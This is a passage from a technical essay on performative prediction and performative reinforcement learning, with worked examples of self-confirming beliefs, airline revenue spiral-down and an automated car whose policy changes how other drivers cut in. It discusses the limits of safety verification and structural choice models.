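A more fundamental difficulty is that D(θ) is ambiguous if people expect the model to change, because their behaviour then depends on those expectations as well as on θ. The effect of Lucas's tax credit likewise depended on what firms expected the government to do next. A borrower who knows that the bank retrains every year has a reason to consider how this year's behaviour will affect next year's model. In the ultimatum games described earlier, people did this when they rejected unfair splits to train an AI. They were responding to the procedure that produces the models, and θ is only its latest result. D could be defined as a function of that procedure instead,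 but a company usually has data from only one procedure.

### Estimates from real deployments

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only deployed models and be useless for models of a different design, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Researchers usually take a real dataset and add a formula for people's responses, most often from strategic classification. Lee and Zrnic did this with credit records for 30,000 people. Because the researchers choose the strength of the response, these experiments can test whether an algorithm works at a given ε, but they can't measure ε in practice. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and also identified the unknown distribution map as a main obstacle to finding optimal models.

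Estimation is easier when a prediction about a person changes only that person's outcome, not their features. For example, a warning that a pupil may drop out of school can lead the school to help, but it doesn't change the pupil's past grades. Researchers then need only the probability of each outcome given the features and the prediction. To estimate this, they need data in which similar people received different predictions, but a single model normally gives similar people the same one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of Wisconsin's early-warning system that tested whether its warnings made pupils less likely to drop out.

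A pilot study may also mislead if the people in it respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for this situation and illustrates them with real data on job-training assignments. In its worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

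The clearest figures from deployed systems are for online search. *Performative Power* (Hardt and colleagues, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. For an estimate, the paper uses an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or 21% of the average for the second slot. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later randomised experiment with a browser extension, in which consistently ranking a result lower distorted traffic at the first position by up to 66%.

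These are large effects of real systems, but most of the change is probably not adaptation. Someone who clicks on whatever is at the top is reacting to the page and may not have learned anything about the ranking policy. D(θ) combines both kinds of response, so a change in the data doesn't show how much of it an interactive model would have missed.

The estimates are also lower bounds. An experiment can show that people respond at least a certain amount to the change it tested, whereas a verifier needs an upper bound on their response to a policy that nobody has deployed. The Kenyan experiment came closer to this by measuring how hard it is for people to change their habits, but a forecast based on those measurements holds only if changing habits is just as hard under the new policy.

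## Models confirmed by data they helped to produce

When engineers check a behavioural model against data collected after deployment, they compare it with b(π), people's behaviour under the deployed policy π. Agreement is good evidence for a guarantee about π, at least for events that happen often enough to measure. It is much weaker evidence about b(π′), behaviour under some other policy π′, because a model can match everything observed under π and still be wrong about every alternative. Engineers rely on predictions of b(π′) whenever they choose between policies or update the software.

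### Retraining towards the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. People respond to model θ with a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + ½γθ²

For example, a café might open for a fraction θ of the day. It earns βθz, where z is the rate at which customers arrive, and pays ½γθ² for staff, so its loss is ½γθ² − βθz. Customers are more likely to come if they expect the café to be open, so z rises with θ.

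An owner who refits takes z as fixed and chooses the best θ for it, which is βz/γ. Since z = εθ, each round multiplies θ by εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, as the convergence theorem requires, θ shrinks towards 0, the only stable point. But substituting z = εθ into the loss gives

PR(θ) = (½γ − εβ)θ²

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the risk is highest at θ = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

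With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the café starts by opening all day and makes a profit of 0.25. If customers kept coming at the same rate, opening for three-quarters of the day would make 0.28. The owner tries it, but fewer customers come and the profit falls to 0.14. Each later cut in hours also looks like an improvement beforehand but reduces the profit. The café eventually closes, and by then its forecast that nobody will come is accurate.

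The theorem that stable models lie within 2Lε/γ of optimal ones is uninformative here, because it allows a distance of 1.5 and θ only ranges from 0 to 1. Miller and colleagues show that if ε is below γ/(2β), and the distribution map meets a further condition, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so standard methods can find its lowest point. The biased coin met the condition on ε, with ε = 0.2 and γ/(2β) = 0.5.

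### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

In game theory, wrong beliefs can survive in a *self-confirming equilibrium* because nobody acts in a way that would test them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the equilibrium. The beliefs can be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise.

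Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which a government chooses high or low inflation. It values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever the government does, but it believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment.

| Government's choice | Payoff it expects | Payoff it would get |
|---|---|---|
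| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

The government chooses high inflation and gets exactly what it expected, so it never learns that it could have had 3. (The paper gives its payoff as 1, apparently by mistake.)

Thomas Sargent's work on American inflation has a fuller version, which QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online economics lecture, reproduces. Unemployment is 5% minus the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation, and it believes that

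unemployment = 10 − inflation

Given this belief, the government's best choice is 5% inflation. People come to expect 5%, so the true equation for unemployment becomes 5 − (inflation − 5), which is the one the government believes. Its only mistake is to treat people's expectations as fixed, which leads it to predict that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10%. Unemployment would in fact be 5%, the same as before, once people expected no inflation.

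Inflation also fluctuates at random in this model, but the fluctuations don't reveal the mistake, because they take people by surprise and people go on expecting 5%. In the terms used for the automated car, the data contain many different actions but only one policy. In QuantEcon's example, the same economy settles at 10% inflation if the government's economists regress inflation on unemployment instead of unemployment on inflation, and the data confirm that model too.

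This account is incomplete as history. Fudenberg and Levine report that *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2006), by Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, argues that a self-confirming equilibrium cannot adequately explain either the acceleration of US inflation in the 1970s or its sharp fall in the 1980s. The paper explains both with a model in which the government keeps revising its estimates.

QuantEcon's lecture *The Lost Conquest*, which follows a 2025 paper by Sargent and Williams, applies the idea to a more recent case, the US Federal Reserve's slow response to the inflation of 2021. A central bank that reacts strongly to inflation makes each rise short-lived. Economists who fit a simple model to the resulting data will find that inflation fades quickly, and may conclude that it would do so without the bank's reaction. In the lecture's simulation, a central bank with the beliefs of 2000,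 when inflation still seemed persistent, would have raised interest rates above 4% before the actual Federal Reserve had raised them at all. The lecture acknowledges a rival explanation based on government borrowing and spending.

The same thing could happen with a car that brakes early for every cut-in. Few cut-ins will lead to a near miss, so they will look fairly harmless in the data. Engineers might then decide that the next version can brake later.

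Fudenberg and Levine contrast self-confirming beliefs with the mistake that Lucas described. In their example of that mistake, a ruler takes one of a farmer's four units of corn in peacetime and all four in war. An econometrician notices that the higher tax brings in more and recommends it for every year. The farmer stops planting and revenue falls to zero, so the ruler discovers the error. A self-confirming belief makes a good policy look bad, so nobody tries it and no contrary evidence appears.

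### How an airline can lose its full-fare passengers

A model can also reach such a state gradually, through routine updating. Airlines sell some seats cheaply and reserve others for passengers who will pay full fare. The number they reserve is the *protection level*. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. The airline overlooks the many people who would pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if there is one.

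*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) works through a version with 60 seats and 50 passengers per flight. Every passenger would pay 400 but prefers to pay 100. The airline uses a standard formula, Littlewood's rule, to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. At these fares, the rule sets that number at the 75th percentile of past full-fare demand.

On the first flight, the airline protects all 60 seats for full-fare passengers and sells 50. It therefore estimates full-fare demand at 50, protects 50 seats on the next flight and offers the other ten cheaply. Ten passengers who would have paid full fare buy the cheap seats, so measured full-fare demand falls to 40. After three such flights, the 75th percentile of measured demand is 40, so the airline protects only 40 seats. It then sells 20 seats cheaply, and measured demand falls to 30.

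| Flights | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

By the end, the airline forecasts no full-fare demand, and the data from hundreds of flights match this forecast, even though all 50 passengers would still pay 400. Better records of the customers the airline turned away would not help, because the example already assumes that the airline counts them.

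The result depends on the number of passengers. With more passengers than seats, the same mistaken model leads the airline to raise the protection level until everyone pays full fare. With exactly 60 passengers, measured demand always equals the protection level, so the data confirm whatever level the airline starts with.

In an earlier account of this work, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulate a flight with 100 seats and random arrivals. The best protection level is 95. The airline's model is wrong about some customers, and without updates it would give a level of 70. Updating it with sales data drives protection down to the worst possible level, so refitting the wrong model does more harm here than leaving it alone. Kleywegt and colleagues mention that some practitioners know of the effect, but their own evidence is theorems and simulations, which don't show how much money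 real airlines have lost this way.

### Calibration as evidence

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as forecast. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A verifier might well ask for calibration, which is a standard test of a probabilistic model. Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasts can pass this test, and much stricter ones, no matter how they influence the outcomes. The theorem covers forecasts that affect outcomes but not people's features, and it does not assume that the effect is smooth. The forecaster issues predictions, observes what happens and adjusts, and its calibration error shrinks roughly as 1/√n over n rounds. For a suitable set of tests, nobody could then tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

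Because such forecasts exist for every possible response, passing the tests provides almost no information about how people respond. An observer could easily conclude that the forecasts have no influence and are simply very good.

Data that a model helped to produce can confirm it even when its predictions are as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, the event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce. A constant forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

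A constant forecast of 100% would also have an error of 0.01 if the event happened 99% of the time. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the first forecast to the second, even if the event is a crash. Calibration supports using a model's probabilities for the system as deployed, but it doesn't show whether those probabilities are acceptable or whether another policy would improve them.

### What a run-time monitor would miss

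Monitoring a running system can reveal that its model fits poorly, but it would detect no problem in the final state of each example above, because the model's predictions are correct.

The invented payoffs for drivers in the next lane show how this could happen on a motorway. Suppose the car always gives way, so drivers cut in during 30% of encounters. The engineers consider giving way only half the time, but their interactive model, fitted to current data, predicts that 30% of drivers would still cut in and that half of those would have to pull back. If the engineers assign a penalty of 1 to each braking and 2 to each pull-back, which is more dangerous, the predicted penalty is 15 + 30 = 45 per 100 encounters, compared with 30 now. They therefore keep the old policy. But once drivers knew the new policy, only the 10% with an urgent need would cut in, and the penalty would be 5 + 10 = 15.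 Because the car still always gives way, the monitor keeps recording cut-ins in 30% of encounters, as the model predicted.

### Varying the policy on purpose

The direct way to test a belief about an untried policy is to try the policy. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage version, in which the learner first estimates the distribution map and then chooses the model that would do best if the estimate were right. They prove that this needs much less data than general-purpose search when the response has a simple linear form.

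The drivers' response doesn't have that form, and cautious trials could mislead the engineers. Suppose they lower the rate of giving way by ten points at a time, and wait at each step until drivers have fully adapted:

| Car gives way | Drivers who cut in | Cost per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30 |
| 90% | 30% | 33 |
| 80% | 30% | 36 |
| 70% | 30% | 39 |
| 60% | 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 15 |

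Results get worse until the rate falls below two-thirds, when drivers with a mild need stop cutting in. Engineers who turned back at the first bad result would never find this out. (Never giving way would cost nothing at all here, but only because these imaginary drivers never misjudge the car.)

Going straight to 50% avoids this problem, but at first drivers still expect the car to give way, so the cost is 45, just as the wrong model predicted. If a tenth of the drivers who haven't yet adapted do so each month, the new policy looks worse than the old one for more than six months, so a short trial would strengthen the false belief. Randomising the car's choice at every encounter doesn't shorten the wait, because drivers have to learn that policy too.

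A trial can also mislead when only one party changes its policy. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that each attract a foreign investor by granting it a monopoly. If one country refuses, the investor puts everything into the other, and the refusal looks disastrous. If both refused, the investor would stay in both, and total welfare would be higher. Similarly, a trial with one company's cars could fail to show what would happen if every company changed its policy.

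Trials can also bring losses, which may deter people from running them even when they would be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a choice between a familiar option worth 0 and an untried one that yields 1 or −1. If the untried option is worth 0.5 on average but the decision-maker expects −0.5, they never try it, even if they value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. If it is worth 0.2 on average and they expect −0.2, an equally patient decision-maker does experiment, but spends only about half the time, after discounting, on the better option.

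Collecting the data for a safety guarantee can cause the accidents the guarantee is meant to prevent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cut-in in 100,000 leaves too little room, engineers would need about 300,000 cut-ins without a dangerous one. At one cut-in every ten kilometres, that would take three million kilometres of driving. If the true rate under the new policy were three in 100,000, they could expect nine dangerous cut-ins during the trial. Simulators and test tracks avoid the danger, but drivers there have less to gain from cutting in and less time to learn.

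Knowing what people want can replace some of this experimentation. Fudenberg and Levine point out that an agency confident of the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay if refused a monopoly, without anyone having to refuse one. The car's engineers could calculate that drivers with a mild need stop cutting in below two-thirds, but they would need to know how much those drivers gain by cutting in and lose by pulling back. While the car always gives way, nobody has to pull back, so the data contain no information about that loss.

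## Environments that depend on the policy over time

Performative prediction treats each prediction as a separate event, but an automated car acts many times on every trip, and each action affects the situation in which it acts next. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest total reward. It normally assumes that the probabilities and rewards are the same whichever policy is in use.

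In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) drop this assumption. In their framework, deploying a policy π produces an environment with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. One of their examples is an automated car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. P_π therefore depends on the policy, a dependence that the formal world model of Dalrymple and colleagues leaves out. Performative stability and optimality are defined as they are for predictions, with total reward in place of loss.

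### A two-state example

Suppose that on each trip a car has ten encounters with drivers who may cut in. It is either driving or has made an emergency stop, which ends the trip. The specification allows at most 5% of trips to end this way. At each encounter the car can give way or hold its speed, and the new policy π is always to give way. With invented probabilities:

| Environment | Stop per encounter, giving way | Stop per encounter, holding speed | Stop within ten, always giving way | Stop within ten, always holding speed |
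|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_π₀ (drivers used to the baseline) | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| P_π (drivers used to the new policy) | 1.2% | 2.0% | 11.4% | 18.3% |

Once drivers know the car always gives way, more of them cut in with little room, so giving way becomes riskier. Holding speed becomes riskier still, because nobody expects it. A verifier that uses P_π₀ computes a risk of 1 − 0.996¹⁰ = 3.9% and approves the policy. After drivers have adapted, the risk is 11.4%.

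If the reward is for avoiding emergency stops, always giving way is also performatively stable. It is the safer choice in both environments, so engineers who retrain on the new data get the same policy again. A stable policy can therefore fail to meet its specification.

The example also shows why this problem is harder than prediction. In performative prediction, new data change how well each model scores, but the engineers can still choose any model they could have chosen before. In reinforcement learning they are in effect choosing an *occupancy measure*, which records how often the car takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The car can only be in a state as often as the transitions bring it there, so when P changes, the set of possible occupancy measures changes too. Under P_π₀, the engineers can choose policies that fail on anything from 3.9% to 9.6% of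 trips. Under P_π the range is 11.4% to 18.3%, and no policy meets the limit while drivers behave this way. (A different policy might meet it in the environment that it would eventually produce.)

Data are also harder to get because engineers observe P_π only through the policy they have deployed. A car that always gives way, for example, never records what would happen if it held its speed. For their results with finite data, Mandal and colleagues have to assume that the deployed policy covers enough of the states and actions that matter.

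### When retraining settles down

Mandal and colleagues assume that transition probabilities and rewards change by at most ε_p and ε_r per unit of change in the occupancy measure d. To make retraining converge, they subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, which favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. Repeated retraining then converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

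λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states and γ is now the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before.

The condition can always be met by making λ large enough, but the required value is high. With two states, γ = 0.9, ε_p = 0.01 and rewards that don't change with the policy, λ has to exceed about 34,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty with two actions is at least 400,000. The reward would therefore have almost no effect on the policy that the theorem covers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

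*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to systems with many states, provided that a limited number of features determines the rewards and transitions. The condition depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. It also requires the sensitivity of the transitions to be below a fixed threshold, and increasing the penalty does not relax this requirement.

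### People who learn slowly

In these results the environment responds to a new policy at once. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let it depend on its own previous state as well:

Pₜ = 𝒫(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

with a similar equation for rewards. Their motivating case is an online platform whose users adapt gradually to each change. They assume that when two different environments face the same policy, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor ε, less than 1, in every round. If a policy stays in place, the environment then approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started.

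For the car, suppose again that a tenth of the drivers who haven't yet adapted do so each month. Then Pₜ = 0.9 Pₜ₋₁ + 0.1 P_π, and the failure rate of the policy that always gives way rises as follows:

| Time since deployment | Drivers who have adapted | Stop per encounter | Trips that end in a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 0% | 0.40% | 3.9% |
| One month | 10% | 0.48% | 4.7% |
| Two months | 19% | 0.55% | 5.4% |
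| Six months | 47% | 0.77% | 7.5% |
| Two years | 92% | 1.14% | 10.8% |
| Eventually | 100% | 1.20% | 11.4% |

A trial in the first month would pass, because engineers could expect about 216 emergency stops in 5,000 trips, or 4.3%, which is low enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate during the trial was below 5%. They would be unlikely to notice the increase from an expected 4.1% in the first half of the month to 4.5% in the second, since chance alone would often produce a larger difference between two samples of 2,500 trips.

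Even if they measured the rise perfectly, they couldn't predict the final rate from it. Suppose instead that four-fifths of the remaining drivers adapt each month, and that the risk per encounter eventually reaches only 0.5%. After one month the risk would be 0.48%, as in the table, but the final failure rate would be 4.9% and the policy would stay within its limit. A single early measurement can't distinguish slow adaptation with a large effect from fast adaptation with a small one. Later measurements would, but by then, if drivers were adapting slowly, the car would already have exceeded its limit.

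Slow learning also makes retraining harder. Rank and colleagues prove a bound for retraining every round in which the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ε), so it is five times as large at ε = 0.9 as at ε = 0.5. They compare this with *delayed* retraining, which leaves each policy in place for several rounds so that the environment can approach its limit, and with a mixed version that also uses the data collected along the way. The mixed version converged fastest in their simulations. However, these comparisons don't account for poor performance during the wait. In the example, the car would exceed its limit from the second month onwards while the engineers waited for drivers to settle.

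The assumption that the environment's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on its starting point is convenient but not always plausible. Drivers in one town may let each other in because everyone does, while in another town nobody may do so. If a few automated cars with the same policy arrive in both towns, each custom could survive, and that policy would then have two different long-run environments.

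### Finding the best policy

Retraining compares every candidate policy in the environment produced by the policy already in use. It is meant to reach a stable policy, which can be worse than the optimal one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for reaching the optimum. The method changes the current policy slightly in random directions and measures how well each variant does in the environment that variant produces. It uses the differences to estimate which direction improves the result, takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

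Their proof covers an objective with a bonus for randomness, and needs several assumptions:

- The transition probabilities and rewards respond to the policy smoothly and at a limited rate.
- Every policy visits every state at least a certain minimum share of the time.
- The bonus for randomness is large enough to outweigh the environment's response.

The smoothness assumption rules out a sudden change in which all the mild drivers start cutting in at once. The assumption that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency is more of a problem for safety. If one of the states is a crash, every policy must crash at least that often, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that has a perfectly safe policy.

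The method also has to evaluate many policies. The number grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted shortfall from the optimum, so halving the shortfall takes at least 16 times as many policies. On a road, each evaluation would have to wait for drivers to learn the variant. The method is more practical in a simulator, but the simulator would need a correct model of how drivers adapt.

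*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces an update rule with a term for how the transition probabilities change with the policy. The paper's motivating example is a bank whose approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of future applicants. In the paper's experiments, the method reached an average return of about 18, while an established retraining method stayed near 0.

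The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. For one family of environments, with rewards between −1 and 1, it allows a final shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.9 is 10 on a scale from −10 to 10. The experiments used a gridworld, a small simulated board where an agent moves from square to square. Basu and colleagues write that this is the field's only available benchmark. So there is no evidence yet of how any of these methods performs with real people.

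### Without a limit on sensitivity

All of these results assume a limit on how sharply the environment can respond. Farina and Perdomo showed that, for single predictions, a mixture of models can be stable without any such limit. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this result does not extend to systems that act repeatedly.

The counterexample is a chain of stages. At each stage the system picks one of two actions. One is safe, and the other has a small probability of ending the run. The environment makes whichever action the deployed policy chooses more often the dangerous one. With ten stages and a 10% risk from the dangerous action, a policy that picks at random survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Suppose the system mixes policies very close to this one, so that each action is the dangerous one half the time. Switching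 to the first action at a single stage then gains nothing on average. Switching at all ten stages appears to raise survival to 67%, the average of 100% if the first action is safe and 35% if it is dangerous. But if the system does switch, the environment makes the first action dangerous every time, and survival falls to 35%.

Mandal calls a mixture *locally* stable if no small change appears to improve it, and *globally* stable if no change of any size does. Local stability is always achievable, however abruptly the environment responds, but global stability isn't, because small risks compound over many steps and an engineer can always find a distant policy that looks better on present data. If the transition probabilities can move at most ε_P from a reference, Mandal's algorithm gets within γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 this is 9, when the total reward can't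 exceed 10. Mandal also proves that some shortfall is unavoidable with a limited number of trial runs, but the proven minimum in this case is only about 0.01, so the smallest achievable shortfall could lie almost anywhere between 0.01 and 9.

### Adding a safety constraint

A system that maximises reward may still break a safety limit, so designers have to specify the limit separately from the reward. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) do this for a learner that faces other agents in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*. In their example, a car is merging into a busy lane. Merging aggressively may provoke another driver to block the car, while hesitating may encourage others to close the gap. They argue that engineers can't model such drivers with a single estimate and a fixed margin of error, because the drivers' behaviour changes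 with the car's policy.

Ganguly and colleagues model the other drivers as an adversary with its own policy. The learner maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case safety score above a threshold. The driver who most harms the reward may not be the one who most harms safety, so the usual method of combining the two into a single objective fails. Ganguly and colleagues instead apply a heavy penalty whenever the safety score falls below the threshold.

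The total shortfall in safety provably grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Individual episodes can still break the safety limit. The bound on regret, the reward lost while learning, contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. The algorithm also chooses the adversary's policy during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road.

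A limit on the probability of failure is closer to what a verifier would check. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) requires the limit to hold under the distribution that the decision itself produces, though only for single decisions. The algorithm collects data under the current decision, picks the best decision that would have avoided failure in every recorded case, deploys it and repeats. It converges if each change in the deployed decision leads to a smaller change in the next one. Until it converges, each round's guarantee covers the new decision under the distribution that the previous decision produced.

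*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a method that turns a model's prediction into a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. The paper proves that once its measure of how strongly people respond reaches 1, no procedure using a finite amount of data collected in advance can guarantee that probability after people adapt in every such environment, unless in some of them the set includes every possible outcome. For a self-driving car, that would mean predicting that the next driver might do anything.

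## Structural models of choice and the limits of their invariance

Economists responded to Lucas by looking for something that stays the same when policy changes. The wants and limits behind people's decision rules may stay the same even when the rules shift. A modeller who knew those wants and limits could work out people's decision rule for any policy, including one nobody has tried. A verifier could then use an estimate of b(π) instead of assuming that b(π₀) still holds.

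These underlying quantities are the *deep parameters* mentioned earlier, and economists call models built on them *structural*. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from a route he often flew. Whether he pays for business class depends on its price and his chance of a free upgrade. If the airline changes its upgrade rules in his favour, the price at which he starts gambling on an upgrade will fall. Past ticket sales can't show how far, because they were all made under the old rules. But his attitude to risk presumably hasn't changed, so an economist who has estimated it can calculate the new price.

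### Preferences, constraints and beliefs

A structural model describes people by their preferences, the constraints they face and their beliefs about what they can't see. When a new policy changes the constraints or beliefs, the modeller holds the preferences fixed and recalculates the best choice.

In the earlier example, which used a model of this kind, drivers with a mild need to change lanes started cutting in once the car gave way more than two-thirds of the time. But the payoffs were invented, and all these drivers behaved identically. In practice, engineers have to infer payoffs from people's choices, and people in the same circumstances choose differently.

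Daniel McFadden's random-utility model deals with both problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) sets it out. Each person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a part vᵢ that the analyst can model and a part that varies between people for reasons the analyst can't see. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability of choosing option i is

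P(i) = exp(σvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(σvⱼ)

This is the *logit* formula. The number σ is large when the unseen part varies little. As σ grows, everyone chooses the option with the highest v, and the abrupt thresholds of the earlier example return.

Suppose that a driver with a mild need gains G if the car lets them in and loses L if they have to pull back, and that staying put is worth 0. If drivers believe that the car gives way with probability q, cutting in is worth

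v = qG − (1 − q)L

Engineers can infer only the product of σ and v from choices, so they can set σ to 1 and measure payoffs in those units. Suppose they have data from three roads where human drivers give way 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and where 17%, 27% and 40% of drivers with a mild need cut in. The log odds of cutting in are −1.6, −1.0 and −0.4. They rise by 0.6 for every ten percentage points of q, which gives G = 2 and L = 4, the same payoffs as before.

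The engineers can now forecast behaviour under policies that were not used on any road in the data. One is always to give way. Another is to give way half the time and turn on a light beforehand to signal it. Cutting in is then worth 2 when the light is on and −4 when it is off.

| Policy | Mild-need drivers who cut in | Mild-need drivers who have to pull back |
|---|---|---|
| Give way half the time, no light | 27% | 13% |
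| Always give way | 88% | 0% |
| Give way half the time, with a light | 45% | 1% |

A curve fitted to cut-ins against the rate of giving way would predict that the light has no effect, because the rate is still 50%. The structural model predicts a large effect because the light changes what drivers believe at the moment they choose.

A well-known defect of the logit formula is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the operator adds an identical blue bus. The formula gives each option a third, so the share who drive falls from 50% to 33%, although the blue bus offers drivers nothing new. The Academy credits Gerard Debreu with pointing out the problem in 1960. McFadden and others developed versions that avoid it, including the mixed logit, which lets tastes vary across the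 population and can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model. These versions require estimating more parameters from the same data.

### Choices that look ahead

Often the value of an option depends on what it makes possible later. *Dynamic discrete choice* models add this. In state s, the value of option k is

Vₖ(s) = uₖ(s) + γ × E[V(s′)]

where uₖ is the immediate payoff, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state that follows and V(s′) is the value of the best option available then. The modeller usually starts from the last period, where there is no future to consider, and works backwards. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the modeller changes the payoffs or the transitions and repeats the calculation.

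This can reverse a prediction. Suppose a driver can squeeze into a tight gap now, which is worth 3, or wait for the next car, which is worth 5 if it gives way and nothing if it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2.25 when cars give way half the time, so the driver takes the tight gap. When cars always give way, waiting is worth 4.5 and the driver waits. A model that held the value of waiting fixed at 2.25 would still predict that the driver takes the tight gap, and would overstate the number of dangerous cut-ins.

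### Different preferences, same choices

These forecasts depend on having found the right payoffs. Economists use the term *identification* for the problem of whether any amount of data could single out one set of parameters. If the engineers had data only from the road where people give way half the time, they would know that v = −1 there, and so that L = G + 2. Any pair of payoffs that satisfies this equation would fit their data perfectly.

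| G | L | Cut in when cars give way 50% of the time | 60% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 27% | 33% | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 27% | 40% | 88% |
| 5 | 7 | 27% | 55% | 99% |

A few hundred observations from a road with a different rate would help to choose between the rows, but a million more from the same road wouldn't. Identifying preferences therefore requires variation in the circumstances people face.

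Some things never vary in baseline data. In this example, every driver who gave way was human. Suppose that embarrassment lowers a driver's utility by 1 when cutting in on a person, but not when cutting in on a machine. The estimates from the three roads include this effect but don't separate it from the others. If an automated car then gives way exactly as often as people did, half the time, the share of mild-need drivers who cut in will rise from 27% to 50%, which the engineers could not have predicted from the baseline data.

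*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2020), a survey of structural models tested against experiments, describes the same difficulty with a planned welfare programme. Some people who qualify may refuse the money because they find it shameful. An economist can measure this only by seeing who refuses, so a programme must already exist. In dynamic models, choices alone also don't generally reveal how heavily people discount the future, so the modeller has to assume a figure or find other evidence.

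### Estimating only what the question needs

An engineer who wants to know what happens if the car always gives way needs only G, not L, because nobody will have to pull back. The engineer could measure G anywhere drivers are already sure of being let in, such as a merge where the law requires traffic to take turns. The drivers there would have to resemble those on the motorway, but the engineer could ignore everything else about their preferences.

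This is an instance of what Heckman calls Marschak's maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010). Jacob Marschak observed in 1953 that many policy questions require only certain combinations of the structural parameters, and that these combinations are often much easier to estimate than the parameters themselves. Heckman recommends the approach as a middle way between complete structural models, whose results can depend heavily on technical assumptions, and experiments that measure the effect of one programme without explaining it.

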